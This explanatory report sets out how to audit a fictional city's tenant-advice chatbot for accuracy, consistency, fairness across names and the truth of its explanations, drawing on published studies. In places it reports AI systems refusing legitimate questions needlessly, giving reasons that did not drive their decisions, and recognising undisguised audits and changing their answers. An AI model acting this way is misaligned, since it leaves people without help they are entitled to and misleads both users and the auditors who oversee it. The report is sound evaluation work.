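Suppose the reference answer to an eviction question in the fictional city contains three claims: the tenant can contest the notice, has 14 days to do so, and must use a certain form. A reply that leaves out only the deadline has a precision of 100%, a recall of 67% and an F1 score of 80%, even though the tenant may miss the deadline and lose their home. Resaro acknowledges that its method gives every claim the same weight. The method also penalises true statements that are missing from the reference answer.

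Resaro published no overall scores, so its account is useful for describing a method but doesn't show how well the assistant performed. For future tests, Resaro suggests running each question several times and measuring whether answers are clear and relevant.

### Causes and benefits

Resaro could also investigate why answers were wrong, because it had access to the documents the assistant retrieved. It measured whether the search found all the necessary documents, whether it returned irrelevant ones, and whether the documents supported the final answer. Lucas and colleagues recommend similar measures. A black-box auditor can't use any of these measures because they require the retrieved passages.

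Links in a reply can give a partial clue to whether the search or the model went wrong. The EBU's graders traced Copilot's statement that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford to a BBC article from 2006, which looks like a search failure. Gemini linked to a White House page on tariffs but misreported its contents, which looks like a model failure. But links don't prove what the model read. The graders found many that didn't support the claims attached to them, and some that led to pages that had never existed.

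Even a perfectly graded sample doesn't measure whether users benefit, because a tenant may misunderstand a correct answer or fail to act on it. Measuring that requires an experiment with people. The UK's AISI had participants research political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine, and tested their beliefs before and after. Knowledge improved by almost exactly the same amount in both groups. Grading the chatbot's answers could not have shown this, because grades don't measure what people would have learned from a search engine. To find out whether its chatbot helps tenants, the fictional city could randomly direct some of them to the chatbot and others to its telephone advisers, then compare how many contest an eviction before the deadline.

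## Testing robustness by repeating and altering requests

The performance phase sends each question once, so it can't show whether a tenant who asks again would get the same answer. The fictional auditor uses the 4,000 robustness queries to test whether the chatbot answers an identical request the same way each time, whether harmless rewording changes the answer, and how well the chatbot handles requests that its documents don't cover.

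The auditor chooses 500 questions and sends each one eight times, four times unchanged and four times reworded. Of these, 400 come from the performance phase, and the other 100 test the limits of what the chatbot should answer. Every request starts a new conversation, and the auditor alternates between unchanged and reworded requests in case the chatbot changes during the test.

### Identical repeats

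Four replies to the same question make six pairs. For each pair, a grader decides whether the two replies give the same advice, ignoring differences in phrasing. If the chatbot tells a tenant three times that they can withhold rent and once that they can't, three of the six pairs disagree. The 500 questions give 3,000 pairs. If 90 questions each have one reply that contradicts the other three, and the replies to the rest all agree, 270 pairs disagree, or 9%.

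The auditor needs this figure before testing any other change. If they had skipped the repeats, compared one reply to each question with one reply to a reworded version, and found that 14% of the pairs disagreed, they would probably have blamed the rewording for all the disagreement, although most of it would have occurred anyway. Some published tests still lack repeats. *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao responses to patient questions* put 20 questions about a lung injury to three chatbots in August 2026, but asked each question only once. It acknowledges that it therefore couldn't estimate how much each chatbot's answers vary.

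Consistent answers aren't necessarily correct. A chatbot that always gives the same wrong deadline has a disagreement rate of zero, so the auditor should report this rate next to the failure rate.

### Rewordings that keep the meaning

*AuditLLM* (Amirizaniani, Roosta and colleagues, 2024) presented an early tool for testing consistency. One language model wrote five variations of a question, and another model answered them. The tool scored how similar the answers were in meaning and highlighted sentences that were at least 60% similar. It didn't repeat identical questions as a baseline. The variations were also supposed to cover a wide range of inquiries, so some of them could have had different correct answers. A similarity score can also easily miss the difference between "you have 14 days" and "you have 40 days".

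A rewording is a fair test only if the correct answer stays the same. "My landlord gave me notice last week" and "my landlord wants me out" sound alike, but the second leaves out the notice and its date, which determine the tenant's deadline. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 60 medical cases in patients' language without adding or removing facts. A physician who hadn't seen any of the replies compared each rewrite with the original and rejected eight, including four that made the situation sound less urgent and one that changed the narrator to a relative.

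The fictional auditor should have a housing lawyer do the same check before sending the 2,000 rewordings. If 13% of the rewordings changed the question, as in the medical cases, about a quarter of pairs would include at least one faulty version. If the application gave different answers in only a fifth of those pairs, that would add about 5 percentage points to the disagreement rate.

Suppose the lawyer has replaced the faulty versions, each question has four different rewordings, and 14% of the pairs of replies to the same question disagree. Identical repeats disagreed 9% of the time, so about 5 points come from the wording, assuming that chance variation is the same for each rewording as for the original. The auditor should calculate the uncertainty from the 500 questions instead of the 3,000 pairs, because pairs from the same question aren't independent. If each inconsistent question has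 one reply that differs from the other three, and inconsistency across repeats is unrelated to inconsistency across rewordings, the 95% interval is about plus or minus 2.6 points.

Grading mistakes affect these figures too. If an LLM judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 had compared the replies, the corrected disagreement rates would be about 5% and 11%, and the wording would account for the 6-point difference.

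*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes a more general version of this comparison. The auditor collects many replies to the original request and to an altered one, and converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The auditor then tests whether the replies to the altered request differ from the original replies by more than the original replies differ among themselves. The method needs only the text of the replies, so it suits black-box audits. However, it relies on distances between embeddings matching human judgments of similarity, which is risky when a single number in a reply can change the advice.

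### Requests outside the documents

IMDA recommends testing whether a chatbot with a limited purpose declines requests that are close to its subject but outside its scope. For example, a tester could ask a flight-booking chatbot to book a hotel.

A question can also be on the right subject but have no answer in the documents. GovTech's tool KnowOrNot tests how a model handles such questions. It generates questions from a document store, then removes pieces of information one at a time to see whether the model still tries to answer. An outside auditor can't remove information from the store, but can compare the city's published guidance with housing law and ask about points the guidance doesn't cover.

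A chatbot that refused every request would pass all these tests, so the auditor also has to count needless refusals as failures. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) introduced a testing platform for language models that scores needless refusals separately, using harmless prompts that a model might mistake for dangerous ones. The platform counts "I do not know" as a failure in these tests but accepts it in its tests for made-up facts.

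The fictional auditor's 100 extra questions include 50 that the documents don't answer and 50 that are legitimate but sound off-limits. For example, "Can my landlord evict me because I was arrested?" mentions an arrest but is about housing. If the chatbot refuses 10 of the 50 legitimate questions, its needless refusal rate on them is 20%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 11% to 33%. A reply that begins "I can't give legal advice" and then correctly explains the rule shouldn't count as a refusal, because the tenant still gets the answer. Hostile requests belong in the security phase.

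### Changing several features at once

Tenants' messages differ in many ways at once. The fictional auditor wants to know the effects of spelling mistakes, an informal tone, an irrelevant personal detail and an obvious label such as "Test case 14". A factorial design tests these features in combination. Each of the four can be present or absent, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations.

Sending all 16 versions of 500 questions would take 8,000 queries. The auditor can instead send only four versions of each question, chosen so that each feature is present in 1,000 of the 2,000 reworded requests and absent from the other 1,000. Every request then provides evidence about all four features, whereas dividing the 2,000 requests among four separate tests would leave only 500 for each feature. The design can also detect interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. For instance,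 the chatbot might handle spelling mistakes in a formal question but not in an informal one.

### The ChatGPT Health triage test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, on January 7, 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) used a factorial design to test its triage advice (how urgently to seek care). Their study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February.

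The team wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They tested each of these 60 case descriptions in 16 conditions, for a total of 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had made a misleading remark about the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as a lack of insurance. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring the symptoms at home to going to the emergency department immediately. Three physicians had set one correct level for half of the case descriptions and two acceptable levels for the rest.

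Of the four features, only the misleading remark had a statistically significant effect, and only in vignettes with two acceptable levels. In those vignettes, the advice shifted in 13.3% of responses with a remark and 3.3% of those without. Of the 32 shifted responses with a remark, 30 were still medically acceptable, which makes the effect less alarming. Only 21 of all 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, which is unsurprising because the remarks included both false alarms and false reassurance.

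Ramaswamy and colleagues didn't repeat any request unchanged. This barely weakens the finding about remarks, because each vignette had eight responses with a remark and eight without, and chance variation affects both groups. It matters more for the service's crisis banner, which links to a suicide prevention line. In one scenario with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results, although the danger was the same. Chance is very unlikely to explain so large a difference. In another scenario, according to the study's supplement, the banner appeared in all 16 responses with results but in only 7 of the 16 without. Without identical repeats, nobody can tell whether the banner appeared in those seven because of the varied details or by chance.

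The study's best-known result is that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was too slow in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%). The 64 responses came from only four vignettes about two conditions, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In another test, of four textbook emergencies including stroke, the service made no such errors in 128 responses. Combining the two sets would lower the error rate to 17%, so the rate depends heavily on which emergencies are chosen. One of the peer reviewers objected that 960 responses aren't 960 separate stress tests if most of the variations don't affect the advice.

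### When the answer format changes the result

All 960 requests used the same basic template. It told ChatGPT Health to rely only on the message and to choose one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first. OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was a "misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios".

Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested how much the template mattered. They couldn't access ChatGPT Health in their region, so they gave the 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the variations in race, sex, remarks and obstacles. They used both the original wording and the physician-checked rewrites, and asked for either a letter or an ordinary written answer. Two LLM judges converted the written answers into letters. The table shows how often the advice in the four emergency vignettes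 was rated not urgent enough.

| Wording of the case | Letter answer | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 35% |
| Patient's language | 21% | 50% |

Asking for a written answer added about 19 percentage points with the original wording and 29 with the patient's language. This suggests an interaction, but four vignettes are too few to establish one. Across all 60 vignettes, the formats differed much less, with 79% to 84% of answers in the acceptable range.

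The written answers were also less dangerous than the 50% suggests. Every answer that the judges rated too low was in the category "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". Many told the patient to get seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high, but the judges had to reduce this advice to one letter. Because the models wrote new answers for each format, the experiment can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

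The effect can also go the other way. For a smaller test, Fraile Navarro and colleagues had language models write new cases under a physician's direction. In one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department in 25 answers given as a letter, but recommended it in all 25 written answers. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers had concluded that natural conversation improves triage in general, but they withdrew that claim after the larger test.

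Newer chatbots have done better on other questions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 5% of its responses to 150 respiratory questions, compared with 9% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13% for Grok 4.1. This doesn't show whether ChatGPT Health has improved, since the products and questions were different.

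A robustness test covers only the kinds of change that the auditor tried. Ramaswamy and colleagues never varied the answer format, so they could not have discovered its effect, however many responses they collected. The fictional auditor can report how the chatbot handled spelling mistakes, informal language, irrelevant details and test labels, but has no evidence about how it handles questions in Spanish or a deadline mentioned in the tenth message of a conversation.

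## Testing fairness by changing only the person described

The fictional auditor knows from the robustness phase how much the chatbot's replies vary when nothing about the tenant changes. The auditor can use the 5,000 fairness queries to check whether the replies also depend on who the tenant is. The most important decision to test is whether the chatbot offers an appointment with a legal adviser, since a tenant facing eviction may need that appointment to keep their home.

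### Parity tests and perturbation tests

IMDA describes two designs for testing bias in decisions. In a parity test, the auditor sends realistic cases from different groups of people and compares the groups' results, such as the share of tenants who get an appointment or the share of decisions that are wrong. In a perturbation test, the auditor changes one characteristic of the person and nothing else in the request. If Emily gets an appointment and Fatima doesn't, although both describe the same eviction notice and unpaid rent, the cause is either the name or chance.

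A parity test also captures differences in what groups ask and how they write. This brings it closer to real use but makes its results harder to interpret, because a group with more tenants facing eviction should get more appointments. IMDA recommends parity tests when the auditor has clearly defined groups, enough cases in each, and a verified correct decision for every case. A perturbation test doesn't need verified decisions, because both versions of a case should get the same decision. It is usually easier for an outside auditor, who has to invent the tenants for either test.

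The auditor can change more than names. IMDA gives the example of a CV mentioning completed National Service, which suggests a Singaporean man even if it never states his sex. It also recommends testing combinations, such as gender and caring for children, and reading the application's explanations as well as counting its decisions. A hiring tool may recommend both versions of a candidate but describe one as "naturally suited for the role" because of their sex.

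### Why measures of fairness conflict

The simplest measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' chances of a favourable decision:

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{offer} \mid A) - P(\text{offer} \mid B)$$

The impact ratio divides the lower rate by the higher one. Under the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a ratio below 80% may indicate bias and needs a closer look. Testers applied this rule to MIND Interview, a tool that scores job candidates. The impact ratio and the difference in rates can lead to different verdicts. If 31% of one group and 29% of the other get an appointment, the difference is 2 points and the ratio is 94%, so the chatbot passes the four-fifths rule. If the rates are 6% and 4%, the difference is still 2 points, but the ratio is 67% and the chatbot fails.

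Neither measure accounts for who needs an appointment. Suppose 500 of 1,000 tenants in group A need one, and 250 of 1,000 in group B. A chatbot that always decided correctly would have a gap of 25 percentage points and an impact ratio of 50%, so it would fail both tests.

An auditor who knows the correct decisions can compare error rates instead. Suppose that in both groups, the chatbot offers appointments to 80% of tenants who need one and 20% of those who don't. By this standard, it treats the groups equally. But 400 of its 500 offers to group A go to tenants who need them (80%), compared with 200 of its 350 offers to group B (57%), so an offer is a less reliable sign of need in group B. As long as the groups differ in need and the chatbot makes mistakes, it can't equalise both the error rates and the reliability of its offers.

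IMDA advises that if a person reviews the decisions, the tester can prioritise giving qualified people in each group an equal chance of approval, because the reviewer can catch unjustified approvals. Without a reviewer, the tester may prefer approvals to be equally reliable across groups. For the fictional chatbot, an equal chance of approval is the better priority even without a reviewer, because an unnecessary appointment wastes an hour, but a tenant who doesn't get a needed one could lose their home.

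A perturbation test largely avoids the conflict because it pairs every tenant in group A with a tenant in group B who has the same problem, so the two groups have the same need.

### The arithmetic of 2,500 pairs

The fictional auditor writes 2,500 different cases, each in two versions that differ only in the tenant's name. The auditor sends the two versions in separate conversations, one shortly after the other.

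| | B gets an offer | B gets no offer |
|---|---|---|
| A gets an offer | 625 | 150 |
| A gets no offer | 100 | 1,625 |

Only the 250 pairs with different decisions affect the gap, which is (150 − 100) / 2,500, or 2.0 percentage points. If $b$ pairs favour group A, $c$ favour group B and $n$ is the number of pairs, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

This gives 2.0 ± 1.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. McNemar's test, the standard significance test for such pairs, uses the statistic $(|b-c|-1)^2/(b+c)$, which is 9.6 here, giving a p-value of about 0.2%.

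Suppose the auditor had instead used 2,500 tenants from group A and 2,500 unrelated tenants from group B, with about 30% of each getting an offer. The margin would then be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{2{,}500}} \approx 2.5 \text{ points}$$

A measured gap of 2.0 points would be compatible with equal treatment. With the same 5,000 queries, separate samples would detect a true gap of this size about a third of the time, compared with nearly 90% for pairs. Pairing is more sensitive because it compares each tenant with another who has the same case.

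IMDA also suggests reporting the decision-flip rate, the share of pairs in which the decision changes. Here it is 10%, much larger than the 2-point gap, but most of the flips are due to chance if identical requests get different decisions 9% of the time. Chance flips should favour each group about equally often, so they don't explain the split of 150 to 100. The flip rate is still worth reporting next to the rate for identical requests, because the overall gap could be close to zero if the chatbot favoured group A in eviction cases and group B in repair cases.

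The auditor used all 2,500 pairs for one comparison. Dividing them among five characteristics would have left 500 pairs for each, and a gap of 2.0 points would have had a margin of 2.8. To test two characteristics with fewer pairs, an auditor can change both ethnicity and sex in every pair and toss a coin to decide which sex goes with which ethnicity. Every pair then provides evidence about both characteristics, as in the factorial design of the robustness phase, but no single pair shows which one made the difference.

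### Audits of hiring

Many published audits with this design concern hiring, where discrimination by human employers is well documented. In one field experiment with more than 83,000 job applications, distinctively Black names reduced the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software, must face claims of discrimination by race, sex and age.

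Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, had 14 models act as a hiring manager deciding whether to call a candidate. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in a distinctively Black or White name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. Of the 13 later models, seven significantly favoured Black names after correction for multiple comparisons, by up to 3.0 points, and the other six had no reliable gap. Only one model represents the 2023 generation, so the evidence is weak for the paper's claim that the bias reversed between generations.

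The direction of a gap can also depend on the question. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models from 2023 and 2024 whether they would hire a candidate and, separately, what they would pay. The models were 14% more likely to say they would hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but most of them offered women less money. An auditor who asked only one of these questions would have missed the gap in the other direction.

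Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, also found lower salary estimates for women. They used 2,484 résumés and five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, with each model playing both a regular recruiter and a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. But these versions differed in more than the person's sex. A woman might be described as an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while the matching man was a "technical" professional and "technical lead". A recruiter could reasonably pay more for technical leadership. When both versions had the same descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in only four of eight combinations, where they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the original gap.

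Realistic instructions can reveal differences in treatment that a simpler test misses. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, told models not to discriminate and found differences of less than 2 points between Black and White candidates. They then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small's gap grew from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Removing Meta's language about diversity made little difference. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. An auditor of a deployed application doesn't have to simulate the deployer's instructions, because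 the application adds the real ones to every request.

Other audits have found no overall effect of names. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found no significant difference between how four open-weight models treated Indian surnames associated with protected castes and tribes and how they treated other surnames.

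Roy and colleagues did find large differences in individual cases. For one version of an IT worker's résumé, GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" a score of 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78. In other cases, the surname from the protected group got the higher score. Chance can produce a few such pairs among thousands, so an auditor should rerun each pair many times before presenting it as discrimination.

Both audits found that the order of candidates affects a model's choice when it compares them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran's models favoured the candidate listed first. In Roy and colleagues' tests, two of the four models chose the stronger of two résumés less than half the time when it came first. Side-by-side comparison also makes the purpose of the test obvious. Vohra and Ravikiran's models nearly always recognised an undisguised audit, and declared a tie whenever two applications had identical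 content. The fictional auditor avoids both problems by describing one tenant per conversation.

*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* mentions two résumé audits of the same version of ChatGPT, one of which found extensive gender and racial bias while the other found neither. A review of earlier work in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that whether a model favours men or women may depend on how the task is framed. The fictional auditor therefore can't assume that a model that passed a hiring audit will treat tenants equally, or predict whom it will favour if it doesn't.

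### Choosing queries that narrow the answer

In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) present a way to test language models for parity with fewer queries. Their method, bounded active fairness auditing (BAFA), builds on Yan and Zhang's idea of considering every model that fits the recorded answers. It needs a pool of texts with known groups and correct labels, and an application that returns a score for each text. BAFA estimates the difference between two groups' AUCs. In one experiment, the application scored the toxicity of online comments, so a group's AUC was the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment about the group scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

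The auditor gets the application's scores for a small sample that covers both groups and both labels. On their own computer, the auditor then trains two copies of BERT, a small language model, to match these scores within a set tolerance. Within that tolerance, the auditor trains one copy to make the difference between the groups over the whole pool as large as possible, and the other to make it as small as possible. The application's true difference should lie between those of the two copies.

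If the two values are close enough, the auditor stops and reports the midpoint. Otherwise, both copies score all the remaining texts, and the auditor sends the application the texts whose two scores differ most. The application's new scores rule out some of the differences that were still possible, and the auditor trains the copies again.

Hartmann and colleagues compared BAFA with stratified sampling, which draws texts at random but keeps each group's share fixed. The table shows how many queries each method needed to bring its average error over 20 runs below a target.

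| Experiment | Target error in the AUC difference | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Toxic comments | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| Occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| Occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The 41-fold saving in the first row comes from a classifier that the researchers deliberately made very biased. The biographies are a more realistic test, because the scores came from GPT-4.1-mini and the difference between men and women was small. BAFA still needed a fifth of the queries to reach the strict target, but it did worse than simple sampling during the first 100 or so queries.

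Knowing when to stop is a bigger problem, because a real auditor has only the interval between the two copies, whereas the researchers knew the true difference and could calculate the error. This interval contained the true difference at least 95% of the time for toxic comments, but only 33% to 37% of the time for biographies, depending on the version of the method, although the misses for biographies were usually small. An auditor can use BAFA for a quick estimate, but shouldn't present its interval as a 95% confidence interval. The auditor would also need to adapt the method to decisions without scores, because the fictional chatbot returns only an offer or no offer.

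### Pooling results when some auditors may lie

Several auditors can share the work of a parity test. Tenants' organisations, for example, may each hold real messages they can't legally show one another. AUDITOPUS, the system in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, lets them pool their results without sharing the messages. Each auditor reports only four counts: the number of its queries about group A, the number of those that got a favourable decision, and the same two numbers for group B.

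The auditors then add up the counts before calculating a gap, because averaging their separate gaps can give a very different result. Suppose one organisation handles mostly evictions, and the chatbot offers appointments to 45 of its 90 tenants in group A and 6 of its 10 in group B. Another handles mostly minor repairs, and the chatbot offers appointments to 1 of its 10 tenants in group A and 18 of its 90 in group B. Each organisation measures a gap of 10 points in favour of group B. Together, 46% of group A and 24% of group B get an offer, a gap of 22 points in favour of group A. The pooled figure is the correct demographic parity gap for these 200 tenants, but it reflects how many more of group A face eviction. Among tenants with similar problems, those in group A fare worse, and a perturbation test would be more likely to detect this.

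To limit the influence of an auditor secretly working for the deployer, AUDITOPUS collects the counts over many rounds, and each auditor sends the same number of queries in every round. Honest auditors draw each batch at random from a fixed set of messages, so their rates stay roughly constant. A dishonest auditor who wants the total to look fair has to keep adjusting their counts in response to what the others report.

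From the second round on, each auditor compares every participant's new counts with that participant's earlier ones. It calculates how far the share of queries about group A and the rate of favourable decisions in each group are from their expected values, in standard deviations. The largest of these three distances, capped at 8, is the suspicion score $S$, and the new counts get a weight of $1/(1+S)^2$. Suppose a participant first reports favourable decisions for half of group A, then for all 150 of its next queries about that group. The new rate is about 12 standard deviations from the expected one, so $S$ is capped at 8 and the new counts get the minimum weight of 1/81.

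The tests used 20 honest auditors and between 1 and 19 liars on three unfair decisions about people's occupations. Without a defence, the unfair decisions passed as fair in 97% of runs. Taking the median of the auditors' rates, a common way to limit the influence of outliers, reduced this to 24%, and AUDITOPUS reduced it to 3%. Every AUDITOPUS failure involved a true gap of 6 points, just above the limit of 5. Comparing participants with their own past also protects honest auditors with unusual cases.

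These results assume that the liars don't coordinate, that nobody can join under several names, and that the company answers the auditors as it answers ordinary users. Liars could also escape suspicion by choosing one false rate and sticking to it. They couldn't then respond to the honest counts, but they could still shift the total in their direction.

### What a change of name leaves out

A name can suggest education, income and citizenship as well as ethnicity, so a difference between the results for Emily and Fatima may partly reflect assumptions about income. Using many names reduces the influence of any one of them, but doesn't remove this problem if all the names in a group suggest the same income. The names may also fail to signal the intended group. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group in each version of a résumé, which also listed affiliations and sometimes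 a language. The models gave the intended answer at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 48% of the time for Native American versions and 8% for White ones, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. An audit that finds no difference for Native American candidates may therefore have used cues that the model didn't recognise.

The invented people may also differ from real ones. Keita and colleagues used résumés from a public collection that its uploader had taken from a résumé-building site. In the fictional auditor's messages, the tenants all explain their problems equally well, whatever their names. If real tenants in one group more often write in a second language or leave out the date of an eviction notice, the chatbot could serve that group badly and still pass every paired test. To find this out, the auditor would need a parity test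 with realistic messages from each group and a housing lawyer to decide who should have got an appointment.

The auditor doesn't see what people do with the chatbot's decisions either. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased recommendations from a language model changed résumé reviewers' decisions, so human review doesn't necessarily remove a bias. In the fictional city, a 2-point gap in offers could grow if tenants in group B are less likely to ask again after a refusal, or shrink if they phone the city's advice line instead.

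## Testing whether the application's explanations are true

The fictional chatbot gives a reason when it refuses a tenant an appointment with a legal adviser. Suppose the reason it gives Fatima is that her income is too high. She may accept the refusal, or work fewer hours and ask again, and either would be a mistake if her income didn't affect the decision. The auditor can use the 2,000 explainability queries to test whether the chatbot's reasons are true.

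### Three meanings of explainability

"Explainability" can mean that users understand a reply, that the cited sources support it, or that the stated reasons actually determined it.

Testing understanding requires people, so the auditor could show tenants some of the chatbot's refusals and ask what they would do next. A stricter test, used in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), is whether people predict a model's behaviour better after seeing its explanations. Checking sources is simpler because a grader can open each one and compare it with the reply, as the EBU's journalists did.

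Neither test shows what caused a decision. A tenant can understand a false reason, and a chatbot can cite a rule that supports its decision even if it would have decided the same way without that rule. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tests for the second problem in legal reasoning. It gives a model the same facts twice, asking once about the right to private and family life and once about the ban on torture, and records whether the verdict changes. Two laws can correctly lead to the same verdict, so the clearest evidence comes from cases where the correct verdicts differ.

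*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) distinguishes explanations that convince people from faithful ones, which accurately represent the model's reasoning. An outside auditor can't observe that reasoning, but can test whether the application's decision depends on the facts cited in its explanation.

### Changing one fact at a time

The test has four steps:

1. Send a tenant's case and record the decision and the reasons.
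2. Send the same case again, to measure how often the decision changes by chance.
3. Change a fact that the chatbot named, and nothing else.
4. Restore that fact and change one that the chatbot didn't name.

If the reasons are faithful, changing the named fact should alter the decision more often than changing the unnamed one.

The auditor first has to work out which facts each reply names. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) asked models to list the three facts that most influenced a decision. When the models used their own words, 93% of the entries changed when they were asked again, partly because of paraphrasing, compared with 24% when the models had to choose from a fixed list. But tenants don't supply a fixed list, so the fictional auditor should grade the chatbot's ordinary explanations.

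The auditor takes the 5,000 decisions with reasons from the fairness phase and selects 300 refusals in which the chatbot named income as the deciding factor. Suppose the chatbot changes its decision in 27 of these cases (9%) when the auditor repeats the request unchanged, 120 (40%) when the auditor lowers the income, and 75 (25%) when the auditor changes only the postcode.

Income matters, since 40% is far above the 9% expected by chance. The postcode also matters, but none of the 300 explanations mentioned it. This omission is the most serious finding, because a tenant who reads the explanation cannot tell that their address counted against them.

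The 180 refusals that stayed the same when the auditor changed the income are harder to interpret. They are evidence that income was not decisive, but the auditor tested only one change per case, and a different change might have led to a different decision.

### Why 180 decisions stayed the same

The new income may still have been above a threshold. If the threshold is $40,000, lowering a tenant's income from $60,000 to $45,000 won't change the decision, even if it depends only on income. Pawar and colleagues found that replacing a fact with a similar value changed decisions less often than replacing it with a very different one.

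Asking the chatbot for the threshold is unlikely to work. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that when models propose changes that would reverse their own decisions, smaller changes are less likely to work.

A change can also be too large. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who earns $50,000, has $4,000 in the bank and is told that this balance is too low. With a complex model, a higher balance may secure the loan, but the applicant could be rejected again if their income and savings rise further. The fictional auditor should therefore try several incomes and make sure that the rest of the message fits each one, because a tenant who earns $15,000 but still mentions working as a surgeon may confuse the chatbot.

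Another possibility is that the chatbot had a second reason to refuse. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for public housing in the United States with assets above the limit and a suitable home of its own. Either fact rules the family out. A language model correctly explained that the assets were too high, but if the family reduced them and reapplied, they would be refused again because of the home.

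This problem is common where rules overlap. Arunkumar V converted seven sets of rules for benefits and computer access into programs that could list every true reason for a refusal. In six of the sets, correcting a single reason almost never reversed a refusal that had several. When the 14 open-weight models with the most room to improve were asked for every reason, the share of their explanations that named enough facts to reverse the decision rose by 14 to 61 percentage points.

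The auditor can check for a second reason by keeping the high income and making everything else about the case favourable. If the chatbot still refuses, income was sufficient for a refusal, even though it wasn't necessary. Pawar and colleagues test sufficiency by replacing the other facts with "unknown", but a chatbot may refuse a tenant because information is missing.

Suppose a much lower income reverses 70 of the 180 refusals. In 60 of the other 110, the chatbot still refuses when income is the only obstacle. This leaves 50 cases, or 17% of the original 300, in which income was neither necessary nor sufficient. Some of these results will be due to chance, so the auditor sends the original, low-income and income-only versions of each of the 50 cases five more times. The whole test takes 1,940 queries. If the pattern holds, the auditor can report that the chatbot gave a false reason in about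 one in six of these refusals.

### How faithful models' explanations are

In one experiment, Pawar and colleagues had models match 100 invented clients with financial advisers. They tested eight configurations, four of them GPT-5.4 with different amounts of reasoning. Changing the first fact a model named altered its choice 73% of the time, compared with 58% for the second and 48% for the third. So the order was informative, but in 58% of responses, at least one unnamed fact had a larger measured effect than the weakest named one. That 58% probably overstates the omissions, because the test compares the strongest of 15 unnamed facts with the weakest of three named ones, and each effect was measured in only three trials.

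Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measure faithfulness from outputs alone. They have a language model edit one fact in a question at a time, then collect 50 responses to each version. For a yes-or-no decision, their measure of a fact's effect is

$$\text{effect} = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the share of "yes" answers before the edit and $q$ is the share after it. If lowering a tenant's income moved the rate of offers from 80% to 40%, the effect would be 0.38. A move from 80% to 75% would give only 0.007. Matton and colleagues then count how often the explanations present each fact as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the effects and these frequencies, so a model gets a high score if it mostly mentions the facts that matter.

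They tested three models, all now old, on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical exams. The brackets contain 90% intervals.

| Questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
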